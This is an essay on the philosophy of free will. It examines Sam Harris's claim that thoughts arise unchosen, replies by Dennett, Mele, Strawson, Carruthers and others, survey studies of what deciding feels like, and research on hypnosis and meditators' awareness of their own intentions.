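Harris supports the fourth step by saying that the explanations people give in psychology experiments never have anything to do with the real causes. This is an exaggeration, since even Nisbett and Wilson thought that people are often right about why they did something. But his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because he allows that the Japanese food may be the true explanation.

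Harris also denies that we even feel free. In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) writes that "the illusion of free will is itself an illusion", meaning that the feeling disappears when a person pays close enough attention. He made the same claim in a 2021 podcast, using films instead of cities. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Sam Harris* (2021), a blog post by the biologist Jerry Coyne, the claim seems to come from Harris's experience of mindfulness, in which he watches thoughts arise and finds no thinker behind them.

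### Choosing a thought before having it

The names come up unchosen for a reason that is more logical than psychological. Suppose the reader chooses in advance that Tokyo will come to mind. To make that choice, she must already be thinking of Tokyo. If she chose that thought too, she must have thought of Tokyo even earlier, and so on. Since she has had only finitely many thoughts, the series must begin with a thought of Tokyo that she did not choose. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument has the same structure, but concerns a person's character instead of her thoughts.

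Bodily actions don't seem to have this problem, since a woman can intend to raise her arm while it is still at her side. A reviewer of the essay collection *Mental Actions* points out that thought seems to have no such gap between setting a definite aim and carrying it out. For example, someone who intends to think of Tokyo is already thinking of it.

This regress does not depend on determinism. Even if an undetermined event in the reader's brain brought up Tokyo, and Cairo might have come up instead with exactly the same past, she still did not choose Tokyo before she thought of it. Harris accepts this point. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, a forum post about his book, he writes that the unconscious operations of a soul would give us no more freedom than those of a brain.

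The exercise is not evidence for determinism, because names would come to mind unchosen whether or not determinism is true. In the version where people think of a film, Harris adds that if we could return the brain of someone who didn't think of *The Wizard of Oz* to its earlier state, she would fail to think of it again and again, "until the end of time". Nobody can discover this by introspection, because nobody lives through the same moment twice. Harris also stipulates that any random events would happen the same way each time, so his prediction could hold even if determinism were false.

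The regress rules out choosing a particular thought in advance, but we can still choose what kind of thought to look for. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, gives the example of someone who wants to know what 288 divided by 12 is. She can set out to think of the number that fits that description, but she cannot set out to think "24", because then she would already have the answer and would not need to think.

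### Setting the stage and waiting

Strawson (2003) argues in *Mental ballistics* that we do very little of this kind of thinking ourselves. He compares the arrival of a thought to a dart hitting the board. Throwing the dart is an action, but its arrival is only a result of that action. In the same way, we can set our mind to a problem, call it back when it wanders, or repeat key words to ourselves, and then we wait for the thought to arrive.

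Strawson tries this on himself. He announces that he is about to think something, without knowing what, and the thought that comes is that swifts live their lives on the wing. Setting himself to produce a thought was an action, but he did not control what the thought would be about. He thinks the same is true when we imagine a pink elephant, and often when we deliberate, since the arguments for and against come up automatically. The idea is still current in the debate about belief and agency. *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness* (Li, 2026) lists three typical positions, one of which is a "ballistic" theory that we are active only in the steps that lead up to a belief.

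Wayne Wu thinks the argument would rule out bodily actions as well as mental ones. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, he asks readers to recall the capital of Britain and to add two and two, and expects the answers to pop into their heads. But bodily movements have automatic parts too. A woman who reaches for a glass does not separately control the speed of her hand, the angle of her elbow and the order in which her muscles contract. If an automatic element prevents a thought from being an action, it also prevents the reach from being one, and nobody ever acts. Wu thinks control over an action requires a good deal of automaticity. A pianist, for example, practices a difficult left-hand passage until it is automatic so that she can play the piece as she intends.

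Still, someone who reaches for a glass knows which glass she will end up holding, whereas someone trying to think of a city does not know which one will come to mind.

Strawson says, much as Harris does, that thinking feels like waiting. Seli doesn't doubt his report but suggests that Strawson's beliefs may have shaped the experience. If so, the experience gives those beliefs no independent support. Seli cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues in which participants who had read essays against free will showed less "intentional binding", the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. The evidence is indirect, because the task involved bodily movement and intentional binding is only a proxy for the feeling of control. But beliefs could also shape the experience in Harris's exercise, because he tells his listeners what they will find while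 they are looking for it, and he has meditated for years.

A commenter on *Book Review* joked that he was an experienced sleeper who regularly entered states in which nothing happens at all, and that he did not mistake this for an insight into the nature of the mind. Close attention may reveal that a feeling of agency was never there, or it may make the feeling go away. The person paying attention would have trouble telling which had happened. Some people who look just as carefully also report the opposite of what Harris does.

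### Seven animals beginning with "g"

In *Mental action*, Alfred Mele (2009) considers a different task, thinking of seven animal names that begin with "g". He allows that, strictly speaking, a person may not be able to try to think of them. But she can try to bring it about that she thinks of them, and she can succeed.

Suppose Ana does this on a train. "Goat" comes at once, followed by "giraffe" and "gorilla". Then "horse" comes to mind, and she rejects it. "Goat" comes back, and she doesn't count it again. She is stuck at three, so she pictures a pond and thinks of "goose". She then goes through apes, lizards and the animals of the African grasslands, and thinks of "gibbon", "gecko" and "gazelle".

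She did not choose any of these names before it came to her. But she chose the task, kept her attention on it, kept count, threw out the wrong answers and changed her method when the names stopped coming. If the task had been to name animals beginning with "h", "horse" would have been a right answer and none of her seven names would have been. Her choice of task therefore affected what she thought.

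People often use such methods. Seli reports that when Mele wants to recall what he had for dinner on a certain day, he asks himself what else he did that day. One of Coyne's readers replied to Harris that, with the April deadline coming up, he was forcing himself to think about his income taxes although he would rather have thought about something else. Wu explains that some such guidance is necessary because memory holds far more than anyone can think about at once. A student who needs an axiom of set theory in an exam, for example, has to recall that axiom and not something else she knows.

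Strawson could accept every detail of Ana's search and say that she repeatedly set the stage and waited. The disagreement is then about whether "gecko" coming to mind was part of something she did. Peacocke would say that it can be. In her example from *Mental Action*, a person needs an adjective to fill a blank in a word game. Some nouns come to mind, she keeps looking, and she thinks of "squishy". Because she was guiding her thoughts toward an adjective, thinking of one was something she did intentionally.

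Whichever description we prefer, Ana's search weakens the third step of Harris's argument. Cairo did not occur to the reader in the first few seconds, but she could have gone through the continents one by one, and then it probably would have. Harris would say that the idea of going through the continents would also have had to occur to her. He would be right, because of the regress, but a search that begins with an unchosen idea can still be under the control of the person doing it.

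### Whether a sentence in the head can be a decision

Peter Carruthers thinks that much of mental life is active. In *Mental actions*, a post about his 2025 book, he gives inner speech and reasoning about the future as obvious cases, and argues that even mind-wandering is as active as strolling aimlessly around an unfamiliar city. However, he also thinks that conscious images and sentences in inner speech are never themselves decisions, which seems to help Harris.

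His reasoning starts from the idea that a decision closes a question. Once Ana has decided to take the company job, the question of whether to take it is closed. Suppose that on Thursday night she says to herself, "I'll take the company job." That sentence alone does not close the question, since she might be rehearsing it to hear how it sounds. It will lead her to act only if she understands it as a commitment and wants to keep her commitments, and this further, unconscious processing is what settles whether she will take the job. Alternatively, she had already settled the question unconsciously, and the sentence merely expresses the result. In both cases, the conscious sentence is not the decision.

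One might object that a signature on a contract also works only because other people recognize it and the law gives it force, yet people enter into contracts by signing them. Perhaps Ana likewise decides by saying the sentence, since she treats such sentences as binding. Carruthers can answer that a decision, unlike a signature, is supposed to work without anyone interpreting it. Mele would also reject the comparison because, as Peacocke explains, Mele regards deciding as the momentary act of forming an intention, which a person does not perform by doing something else.

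If Carruthers is right, people are mistaken about which event in their minds is the decision, but their conscious thoughts might still affect it. Ana may hear herself say the sentence, notice that it makes her think of her father, and reconsider. The sentence would then have contributed to a decision without being one, so her conscious thinking would not have been bypassed.

### Dennett's reply and Harris's answer

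Daniel Dennett reviewed Harris's book, and Harris replied in 2014. In the journal version, *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), Dennett agrees that introspection does not support the traditional picture of a soul that makes decisions independently of any cause. He answers "True, but so what?" to Harris's claim that we don't know what we intend to do until the intention arises.

Dennett disputes the claim that we are not free to do what doesn't occur to us. He describes a bridge player who thoughtlessly wins a trick with her ace. It never occurred to her to play the six. If we rewound time and put her in exactly the same state, she would play the ace again. But in slightly different circumstances she would have seen the point of holding back the ace and played the six, whereas a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card would still have played the ace. For Dennett, freedom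 is this ability to respond to differences that matter, and a single lapse does not show that the player lacks it.

Dennett also thinks Harris looks for control at the wrong moment. Once a tennis serve is on its way, the player cannot influence the unconscious machinery that determines whether she returns it with a lob or a hard backhand. But she can influence it beforehand, and her strokes are still voluntary. Harris accepts that we can arrange our circumstances, for example by clearing the house of sweets, but says we cannot know why we managed to do it today and not yesterday. Dennett replies that we often know exactly what train of thought led us to do it.

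Dennett's broadest objection is to the "conscious witness" who sees decisions appear without seeing what produced them. He says that Harris reduces the person to this witness and then finds, unsurprisingly, that it does nothing. The brain processes that produce a decision are also part of the person. Dennett also questions what Harris means by authoring a thought. If it means choosing the thought before having it, the regress shows that nobody could ever do so, yet Harris still presents himself as the author of his books.

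Harris answers that he was distinguishing what people experience from what they don't, not proposing a theory in which the person is a tiny witness. He says that most people feel they are the conscious source of their thoughts, and that telling them the unconscious causes are "also me" doesn't help. He compares compatibilists to people who comfort believers in Atlantis by telling them that Atlantis is real and is Sicily. Sicily exists and fits some of the stories, but it is not an advanced civilization that disappeared under the sea.

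The comparison with Atlantis is fair only if people believe in something equally impossible. Some may well believe that they are the ultimate source of what they do, but they are less likely to believe that they choose each thought before having it. We say that a name has slipped our mind, or that an idea came to us in the shower, and nobody takes this to mean that we lack free will.

Harris and Dennett agree about a great deal, including that people plan, learn and respond to reasons, and that a person with self-control differs from one without it. They disagree about blame, and here Harris relies on a different argument. The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a short putt that he was sure he could have holed. Dennett says that we test such a claim by looking at similar putts. Harris agrees that this measures Austin's skill, but adds that with every atom in the same place Austin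 would have missed that putt a trillion times in a row. He concludes that it makes no sense to blame Austin, except to get him to try harder. This is close to the consequence argument, and noticing how names of cities come to mind does not strengthen it.

### Picking a city and weighing reasons

Harris considers the city exercise a good test because nothing restricts the choice. But this also means that no answer is better than another, so the reader can take whatever comes up, as Libet's students could.

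Suppose instead that Ana is looking for a city where she can spend a weekend with her brother and father. It has to be within two hours' drive for all of them, and her father can't manage stairs. Tokyo may still pop into her head, but she will dismiss it. As before, she doesn't choose which names come to mind, but she now keeps or rejects them depending on whether they meet her requirements. She can also make a mistake, which is impossible for someone told to pick any city.

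Harris does consider a decision with reasons on both sides, which is whom to invite on his podcast. He takes his time and has arguments for and against each guest, but he says there is "some math going on" among them that he cannot observe, and eventually he just decides. Then, as he is about to send the email, he remembers something in an article he has read and switches to the other guest. He says such reversals always come out of the darkness. But the content of the article explains this one. Although he didn't choose to remember it at that moment, he would presumably have sent the email if it had said something different. The Scientific American column *Will This Post Make Sam Harris Change His Mind About Free Will?* makes a similar point. The columnist wanted to respond to a video of Harris because of what Harris said in it, and would have wanted to respond if he had read a transcript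 instead.

It is still unclear why one reason outweighs another. Ana can say that $5,000 a year mattered more to her than her promise, and that $1,000 would not have. If we ask why she draws the line there, she will eventually run out of answers. Someone asked why they thought of a particular city runs out almost immediately, whereas Ana does so only after telling us a good deal about what she cares about, which is what her brother has in mind when he blames her.

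Libertarians can also use this difference. Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, calls Harris's rejection of their view ill-informed and defends libertarianism by explaining Robert Kane's theory. Kane finds free will in hard choices, where a person is torn between two sets of reasons and nothing determines which she will act on. Kane need not claim that she chose which reasons came to mind. His theory faces the objection that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck, but Harris's exercise does not strengthen that objection.

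Harris's argument is stronger when something important fails to come to mind. Suppose Ana promises to drive her father to the doctor one Tuesday, and on the day it doesn't occur to her. She could not have decided to go, just as the reader could not have picked Cairo, because the option wasn't there for her to weigh. Her brother can still ask why she hadn't written it down. Harris would say that writing it down may not have occurred to her either. That is a reasonable excuse the first time, but a poor one if she has already missed two appointments this year.

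## Surveys of what making a decision feels like

Harris says the feeling of being free disappears when he looks at it closely enough. Other philosophers have looked just as closely and report that it stays. In the last minute before Ana sends her email on Friday, it seems to her that she could still take the hospital job. Some of these philosophers would say this feeling is evidence that she can. If they are right, nearly everyone has evidence of free will whenever they make a decision.

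### From feeling free to being free

Capes, in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, examines a version of the argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Our experience of freedom is accurate, unless we have good reason to think it isn't.
2. In that experience, we seem able to do otherwise even with the same past and the same laws of nature.
3. If that is how things seem, and the experience is accurate, then libertarianism is true.
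4. Therefore, unless we have good reason to think otherwise, libertarianism is true.

Philosophers have traditionally supported step 2 by describing their own experience, as Searle and Campbell do. *Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols, 2013) also quotes the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who wrote in 1960 that the incompatibilist's description matched what he found when he looked inward, and added, "I cannot believe that others do not find the same."

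Campbell and the philosopher Timothy O'Connor also defend step 1. Campbell thought we should accept the impression that a choice lies with us unless we have good reason to doubt it. O'Connor says it seems to him that he produces his decisions himself in view of his reasons, that the reasons don't cause them, and that he could have decided differently. He grants that this could be an illusion, but he thinks we rightly assume that things are much as they appear. He also thinks that anyone who drops this assumption for choices will have trouble keeping it for the rest of what we know about the world.

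### Spinoza's and Mill's replies

Spinoza gave the best-known reply to step 1 in the seventeenth century. He held that people think they are free only because they know what they are doing but not what causes them to do it. In Pereboom's modern version, our desires and decisions have causes in the brain that we are not aware of, so we would feel just as free if those causes determined everything we did. In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel gave the example of a timid man in a hypnotist's audience who stands up and makes a speech. The man may sincerely say he felt completely free, although the hypnotist's earlier instructions caused him to do it.

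Lehrer answered that evidence does not have to be infallible. A person can be deceived about almost anything she sees or hears, but that doesn't mean seeing and hearing give her no evidence. Capes agrees, and says the feeling stops being evidence only when someone has a good reason to think it is misleading. The man in the audience has such a reason if he knows he has probably been hypnotized, but most of us usually have no such reason.

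This is a fair answer to the bare possibility of error, but Spinoza's objection is stronger. People often fail to notice the causes of their choices. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right were unaware of what had influenced them, and Ana might be too if the order of the letters affected her. Her failure to notice anything that determined her choice is therefore poor evidence that nothing did. It may still be reasonable for her to trust the simpler impression that the choice was up to her, if that impression doesn't include a claim about causes.

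In 1865, John Stuart Mill thought that step 2 misdescribes the experience. He argued that we can be conscious of what we do and feel, but not of what we are able to do. For example, someone knows she can lift a heavy suitcase because she has lifted it or one like it before, not because she feels an ability inside her.

Mill also asked what people have in mind when they think they could have acted otherwise. A man who decides not to commit a murder could have committed it, Mill says, only if his desire to do so had been stronger than his horror of murder. Mill thought that whenever we imagine having acted differently, we imagine that we knew or wanted something else. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum wrote in 1952 that the feeling that we could have acted otherwise shows only that we acted on our strongest desire and would have acted differently if another motive had prevailed. If Ana later thinks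 "I could have stayed", she may be picturing a Thursday night on which she thought more about her father. Determinism is compatible with that thought, as it is with the conditional analysis of "could have".

O'Connor and Mill both make claims about what choosing is like for people in general, and they cannot both be right. In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) suspected that philosophers' theories affect what they find when they introspect, or at least how they describe it, and proposed asking people who had no theory to defend.

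### Ninety-six students and a tough decision

Nahmias and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to 96 students in introductory philosophy classes who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined that they had made a tough decision between two alternatives and were thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". It might help, the instructions added, to remember a real decision. The students then picked the description that best matched what they would mean by that thought:

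- They could have chosen otherwise "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same".
- They could have chosen otherwise "only if something had been different", for instance if other considerations had come to mind or they had felt other desires.
- Neither of these.

Of the respondents, 62% chose Mill's side, 35% chose the other side, and 3% chose neither. A smaller survey of 33 people tested J. L. Austin's remark about a short putt he missed, which he insisted he could have holed in exactly the same conditions. Only 24% thought they would mean this if they said they could have holed a putt they had missed. Another 43% would mean that they could have holed it only if something had been different, and 24% that they hole some putts like that and miss others.

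A libertarian can accept these numbers but reply that the students may have assumed the "something" was under their control. If Ana says she would have stayed only if she had thought harder about her promise, she may also believe that how hard she thought was up to her, even if everything before that moment had been the same. Nahmias and colleagues mention this reply and wonder whether people feel that they control which reasons come to mind. Harris's city exercise suggests that often they don't, although Ana's search for animal names shows that people can have some influence over what comes to mind.

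The researchers also had twelve people choose one of three apartments to live in and say aloud whatever went through their minds as they decided. They mostly listed what they liked and disliked, such as hardwood floors or a long trip to campus, and then took the apartment that attracted them most. Nobody described a self that stepped in to settle an open question. But the choice was easy, and people may not mention an experience that accompanies everything they do.

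Training people to notice more creates its own problems, as a 1927 experiment illustrates. The psychologist Honoria Wells had six people, including herself, choose between pairs of drinks with nonsense names hundreds of times and describe each choice. At first the participants tended to sound passive, and one reported that a drink called Ziv "seemed to draw me". Later they said they were missing something in the act of choosing, and were told to watch for it. They soon reported a "consciousness of action", a phrase from a theory Wells was defending. Wells compared them to beginners at a microscope who learn to see what was there all along. They may instead have learned to have, or to describe, the experience the theory predicted.

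### Fifty cents for an endangered tree

Deery and colleagues thought the 2004 questionnaire had four weaknesses. It told students to think "I could have chosen otherwise" without checking whether they had felt this when they decided. It asked about past decisions, so the students were no longer having the experience. It may not have been clear what "exactly the same" was supposed to cover. And it asked about tough decisions, and people sometimes express commitment to such decisions by saying they had no alternative. According to legend, Martin Luther said "Here I stand. I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his writings, yet he may well have felt that it was up to him whether to renounce them.

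Their own experiments, which they ran online, had three stages. In one of them, a participant learned that she had $0.50 to give to one of two charities, each protecting an endangered species of tree, and that the researchers would really donate the money. It then went as follows:

1. Before choosing, she rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far she agreed that it felt as if she could choose either charity. Only people who gave at least a 5 went on.
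2. She read an explanation of determinism under the name "causal completeness". Earlier events, it said, fully cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. If we could replay the past up to the moment when Barack Obama chose Joe Biden as his running mate, with the same thoughts going through his mind, he would choose Biden again. She then answered true-or-false questions. If she got one wrong, she received a correction and a second, similar question, and if she got that wrong too, she did not continue.
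3. She rated how far she agreed that, even though both choices had felt open to her, she could not really have made a different one if causal completeness is true.

Across all the experiments, more than 91% of participants reported the feeling in the first stage. The table shows the average ratings in the last stage. The midpoint of the scale is 4, and a higher number means that people saw a conflict between their experience and determinism.

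| What participants decided or considered | People | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining a sled they could steer left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagining that they had steered the sled years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagining a gift to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Making a real gift to one of those charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Making a real gift to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
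| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid a bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which of the buttons paid the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

The last two rows come from a follow-up experiment in which the correct button earned five cents. The researchers dropped the words "even though" from the final statement, in case they encouraged people to agree. They also asked a separate group about a feeling that is obviously compatible with determinism. People in this group agreed that, before pressing, they didn't know which button paid the bonus. They rejected the statement that, if causal completeness is true, they had known for sure, giving it an average rating of 2.66. This suggests that people were not simply agreeing with every statement they were shown.

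Deery and colleagues conclude that libertarians have correctly described what making a decision feels like, but not that libertarianism is true. They say that they are not inclined to treat the feeling as evidence that our actions are undetermined.

### Why the surveys disagree

The disagreement does not seem to arise from the fact that the students in 2004 were thinking about past decisions. Deery and colleagues expected judgments about the past to be more compatibilist, but people who imagined steering the sled years ago gave slightly higher ratings than those who imagined doing it now, and the difference was not statistically significant. Making the choice real, or giving it moral weight, also had little effect.

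A better explanation is that the researchers asked different questions, and a single person could consistently give the majority answer to both. Suppose Ana thinks she would have stayed only if something had been different, such as how much she thought about her father. She would then choose Mill's description in the 2004 survey. If someone then told her that earlier events fully caused everything, including how much she thought about her father, she might well agree that in that case she couldn't really have chosen differently. Her second answer is about what she thinks follows from determinism, and she can give it without having felt that her choice was undetermined.

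The training also makes agreement more likely. Participants had just read that, under causal completeness, events leading up to a decision make it the case that the decision "had to happen", and the statement they then rated nearly restates this. Two reviewers raised a version of this worry. Deery and colleagues replied that the sled experiments used other words, with people rating whether there was "something mistaken" about how the decision felt, or about what they had said of it. The reply has some force, since people still tended to agree, but the two sled averages are the lowest of the six that concern the ability to choose. As the researchers suspected, the sled may also have felt less like a decision, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the wording.

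*Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma and Inarimori, 2025), a review of this research, raises related doubts. Participants recalled their experience after learning about determinism, which may have changed how they remembered it. They could also have passed the true-or-false questions by guessing, since someone who guessed on both questions, with a second chance at each, would pass 9 times out of 16. Most people were probably not guessing, though, because only about 21% got the first question wrong, and guessers would have got it wrong half the time.

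The follow-up with the buttons also leaves an important compatibilist interpretation untested. On this view, when Ana feels on Thursday that both jobs are open to her, she is feeling that she doesn't yet know which she will take. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart interpreted "the plate fell, and it could have broken" in a similar way, as meaning that, for all the speaker knew before it landed, it was going to break. Openness of this kind is compatible with determinism. But as Honma and Inarimori point out, the participants were asked about not knowing which button paid the bonus, whereas the compatibilist's claim is about not knowing which button one will press.

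### Taking determinism for bypassing

People may also reject determinism because of what they mistakenly think it implies. In 2011 Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued that this is why people say it rules out free will. Some think it means that their deliberation is bypassed, as if every decision were like that of the parent whose phone rejects the call while she is still deciding. Someone who imagines this will naturally say that their experience of choosing would be mistaken, and compatibilists would agree.

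Deery and colleagues designed part of their training to prevent this confusion. They asked participants whether, according to causal completeness, Mount St Helens would still have erupted in 1980 without the earthquake that caused the eruption in their simplified account. The right answer is no, because under determinism later events depend on earlier ones. About 21% of participants got this wrong at first, and fewer than 3% still did after a correction. But a person can understand that the eruption depended on the earthquake and still think that her own thinking did nothing if earlier events caused her decision.

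A 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues suggests that people often misunderstand determinism. According to Honma and Inarimori, the researchers described a deterministic scenario, gave people a basic comprehension test, and divided those who passed into three groups. Each group rated four statements that expressed one kind of misunderstanding. About 95% of the group that saw statements about bypassing agreed with at least one, and the figure was about the same for the group that saw statements about fatalism. In the third group, about two-thirds agreed with at least one statement that introduced chance or openness into the deterministic scenario.

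The 95% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, since it includes people who accepted just one of the statements. But it does show that people can pass a simple test without understanding determinism. People who confuse determinism with bypassing will tend to see a conflict with free will where compatibilists see none, while people who bring chance back into the scenario may see no conflict because they aren't imagining a deterministic world.

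Some evidence suggests that misunderstanding alone did not produce the results of Deery and colleagues. In two of their seven conditions, people who needed a correction gave lower ratings than those who didn't, for example 4.82 against 5.96 when imagining a gift to a tree charity. If confusion explained the ratings, we might expect the confused people to have given higher ones. However, the training corrected two opposite mistakes, thinking that outcomes don't depend on causes and thinking that causes leave decisions partly open. The lower ratings may come mainly from people who had made the second mistake.

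More general surveys about free will, which ask people whether someone in a deterministic world acts freely, do not settle the matter either. Honma and Inarimori cite studies with conflicting results, including a 2014 study by Murray and Nahmias that suggests most people have compatibilist intuitions and a 2013 study by David Rose and Shaun Nichols that suggests the opposite.

### Not feeling a cause and feeling no cause

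If people tend to judge that their experience conflicts with determinism, they might be misjudging the experience. The compatibilist philosopher Terry Horgan thinks they are. In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, he asks readers to raise a hand and close it into a fist. He says this feels like moving the hand oneself, not like watching a wish cause the movement. When a closing door bumps someone's arm forward, or her eye twitches because she is irritated, the movement does feel like the effect of a cause, and she has no sense that she could have refrained. Horgan finds it virtually impossible to imagine experiencing the same movement in both ways.

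It seems to follow that we experience our actions as having no determining causes. But Horgan distinguishes two claims:

- Ana does not experience her decision as determined by earlier events.
- Ana experiences her decision as not determined by earlier events.

Horgan thinks that by attending to our experience we can establish that it doesn't show whether our decisions are determined, but not that it shows they are undetermined. He thinks we slide from the first claim to the second without noticing. Similarly, a photograph of a street doesn't show whether the people in it speak French, but that doesn't mean it shows that they don't.

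Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, describe another source of confusion. The causes we are used to perceiving are like one billiard ball hitting another, where one change visibly produces another and nobody is doing anything. Acting doesn't feel like that, but many causal processes don't seem like that to us either, including the nervous system's control of heartbeat and digestion, which we normally don't experience at all. So a person can correctly notice that her decision doesn't feel like a collision of billiard balls and wrongly infer that it feels as if it had no determining causes.

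Horgan also has an explanation for why people give incompatibilist answers when asked about determinism. He thinks the standard for calling an action free varies with the conversation. If we want to know whether to blame a man for handing over his wallet at gunpoint, we say he did not act freely. In another conversation we might say he chose freely, since he could have refused. When someone raises determinism, Horgan thinks, the standard rises as high as it can go, and only an action outside the causal order would count as free. Survey participants would then judge their experience by a standard they don't normally use, without noticing the change.

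His positive case for compatibilism comes partly from animals. A bear benefits from a sense that it can get the ripe berries on a nearby bush, and from a sense that a boulder rolling toward it will keep coming whatever the bear does. The feeling of "I can" is useful because it picks out what the animal's movements can affect. Adding the idea that those movements are undetermined would not make the feeling more useful.

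Deery (2014), in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*, makes two objections to Horgan. The first, borrowed from Nichols, is that we don't feel the causes of a headache either, yet nobody concludes that headaches are undetermined. Horgan therefore needs to explain why people would make this mistake about decisions in particular. The billiard-ball comparison might help him, because a headache is not something we seem to do, so there is less of a contrast to mislead us. Deery's second objection is that someone making a decision attends to the options ahead of her, not to what caused her to be where she is. Horgan needs to explain why the future seems open, like a path that forks, and it is not obvious that a failure to notice past causes explains this.

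### Two ways for a feeling to be accurate

Deery prefers to accept, at least for the sake of argument, that people's reports are right and that their choices seem undetermined in experience. He argues that compatibilism is consistent with this, using color as his model. A ripe apple looks as if it has a simple property, redness, spread over its surface, but physicists have found no such property. If we concluded that every experience of color is an illusion, we would have no way to distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that an experience of red would be perfectly accurate only in a world where objects had this simple redness, but is accurate in an ordinary sense if the apple has whatever property normally causes us to see red.

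Deery applies this to a woman who wakes in the night and thinks about switching on the light. She feels that she can either switch it on or stay still. In a second version, a drug has paralyzed her without her knowledge, and she feels exactly the same. If determinism is true and the feeling is of an undetermined choice, it is inaccurate in both versions. But something about it is clearly right in the first version and missing in the second. Deery answers that the feeling is accurate in the ordinary sense when whatever normally underlies it is in place, which is not the case for the paralyzed woman.

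This is useful to the compatibilist, since we do need to distinguish the two women, but it may not satisfy people who thought they had the freedom they seemed to feel. Harris could repeat his complaint that the compatibilist has found a real island and called it Atlantis. Deery concedes that he has not yet shown that the ordinary properties are close enough to the ones we seem to experience. He offers the theory as the best fallback for a compatibilist if the experience turns out to be libertarian. Horgan and Timmons doubt that a fallback is necessary. They say nobody can confirm by introspection that a choice seems undetermined, as opposed to merely not seeming determined, whereas anyone can confirm by looking at an apple that its color seems to be on its surface.

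If the experience is libertarian, Deery suggests that background beliefs may have shaped it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Some evidence indicates that people who grew up among buildings full of right angles are more susceptible to it, perhaps because they formed unconscious expectations about how lines meet. Knowing that the lines are equal does not make them look equal. A background belief that choices are undetermined might likewise make them feel undetermined, even to someone who has come to doubt it. The feeling would then not support libertarianism, because it would come from the belief it is supposed to justify. Deery admits that there is no definitive evidence for this effect in the experience of acting.

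### What no experience could represent

Capes thinks that the argument from experience would fail even if steps 1 and 2 were true. Suppose that choices seem undetermined and really are. Libertarianism still doesn't follow, because it claims both that we have free will and that free will requires our behavior to be undetermined in some relevant way. Many compatibilists could accept that some choices are undetermined, since they think free will can exist whether or not determinism is true. To support libertarianism over their view, an experience would have to represent indeterminism as a requirement for free will, and Capes argues that no experience could do this. Ana may feel that she could have stayed in town, but she can't feel that she would have been unfree without that ability. Whether she would have been is a question for philosophical argument, such as the consequence argument.

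This objection defeats step 3 without depending on any survey. Even if everyone reported a libertarian experience, the reports would not show that compatibilism is false. At most, they would show that the experience of choosing is inaccurate if determinism is true, or might affect our view of what people ordinarily mean by "free will".

Capes nevertheless thinks that the feeling supports the claim that we have free will. He compares the feeling to seeing an apple on a table. Apples must have a certain genetic structure, which nobody can see, but the look of the apple is still a reason to believe an apple is there. In the same way, Ana's sense that the decision is partly up to her is some reason to believe it is, whatever free will turns out to require. He does not claim that the feeling accompanies everything we do. When he pulls his toddler out of the way of a bus, he says, he has no clear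 sense that he could have done anything else.

Van Inwagen imagined that Martians implant a device in every human brain at birth, and that the device causes all the person's decisions according to a program. He argued that introspection can't reveal whether we have free will, because it can't reveal whether we have such a device. Capes replies that evidence for a claim need not be evidence for everything that follows from it. For example, an animal's looking like a zebra is evidence that it is a zebra, but not evidence that it isn't a mule with painted stripes.

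However, we can ignore painted mules at the zoo because we know from other sources that they are rare. How much weight Ana should give to her feeling also depends on what else she can find out, which depends on what free will is. If free will is responsiveness to reasons, she can look at how she has decided when the reasons were different, and ask what she would have done for $57,000. If it requires an undetermined choice, she has little other evidence, because physicists have not settled whether determinism is true and she never faces the same decision twice with exactly the same past. The feeling of freedom is therefore easier to confirm on a compatibilist account than on a libertarian one, although libertarians have relied on it most.

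## Meditators and hypnotizable people timing their own intentions

The surveys gave equal weight to everyone's report of what choosing feels like. Harris would not, because he thinks his years of meditation have shown him something that most people miss. If practice does make people better observers of their own decisions, experienced meditators should report their intentions differently from other people. Psychologists at the University of Sussex therefore gave experienced meditators Libet's clock task. They also tested people who respond strongly to hypnosis, who may be unusually unaware of their intentions.

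### An arm that seems to rise by itself

A hypnotist tells a woman that her outstretched arm will float upward as though a balloon were pulling it. The arm rises, and she is astonished because she did not feel herself lift it. Yet only her own muscles can have raised it, and *Hypnosis and the conscious awareness of intentions* (Oxford University Press), by researchers at Sussex, points out that nobody can hypnotize people against their will. She seems to have raised her arm voluntarily, even though it felt involuntary.

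The psychologist Zoltan Dienes explains this with his cold control theory, which starts from the idea that a mental state is conscious only if the person also has a thought that she is in it. Philosophers call these higher-order thoughts, or HOTs, and "cold" control is control without accurate HOTs. The woman intends to raise her arm, and the intention works normally, but she keeps up the false thought that she is not doing it.

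A rival theory holds that hypnosis weakens control, so that the arm moves without any intention directing it. Dienes, Lush and colleagues, in *Hypnosis as self-deception; Meditation as self-insight*, cite evidence that people responding to hypnosis can do things that take deliberate control, such as suppressing a habitual response. They also describe experiments that rated hypnotic responses from 0 to 5. Alcohol strengthened the responses by 0.8 of a point, and magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain did so by about a third of a point. Both are thought to make people less aware of their own mental states. Alcohol also weakens self-control, so the alcohol result alone fits either theory. But hypnotic responses became about half a point weaker after a difficult task had worn down people's self-control, which is hard to explain if weak control produces them.

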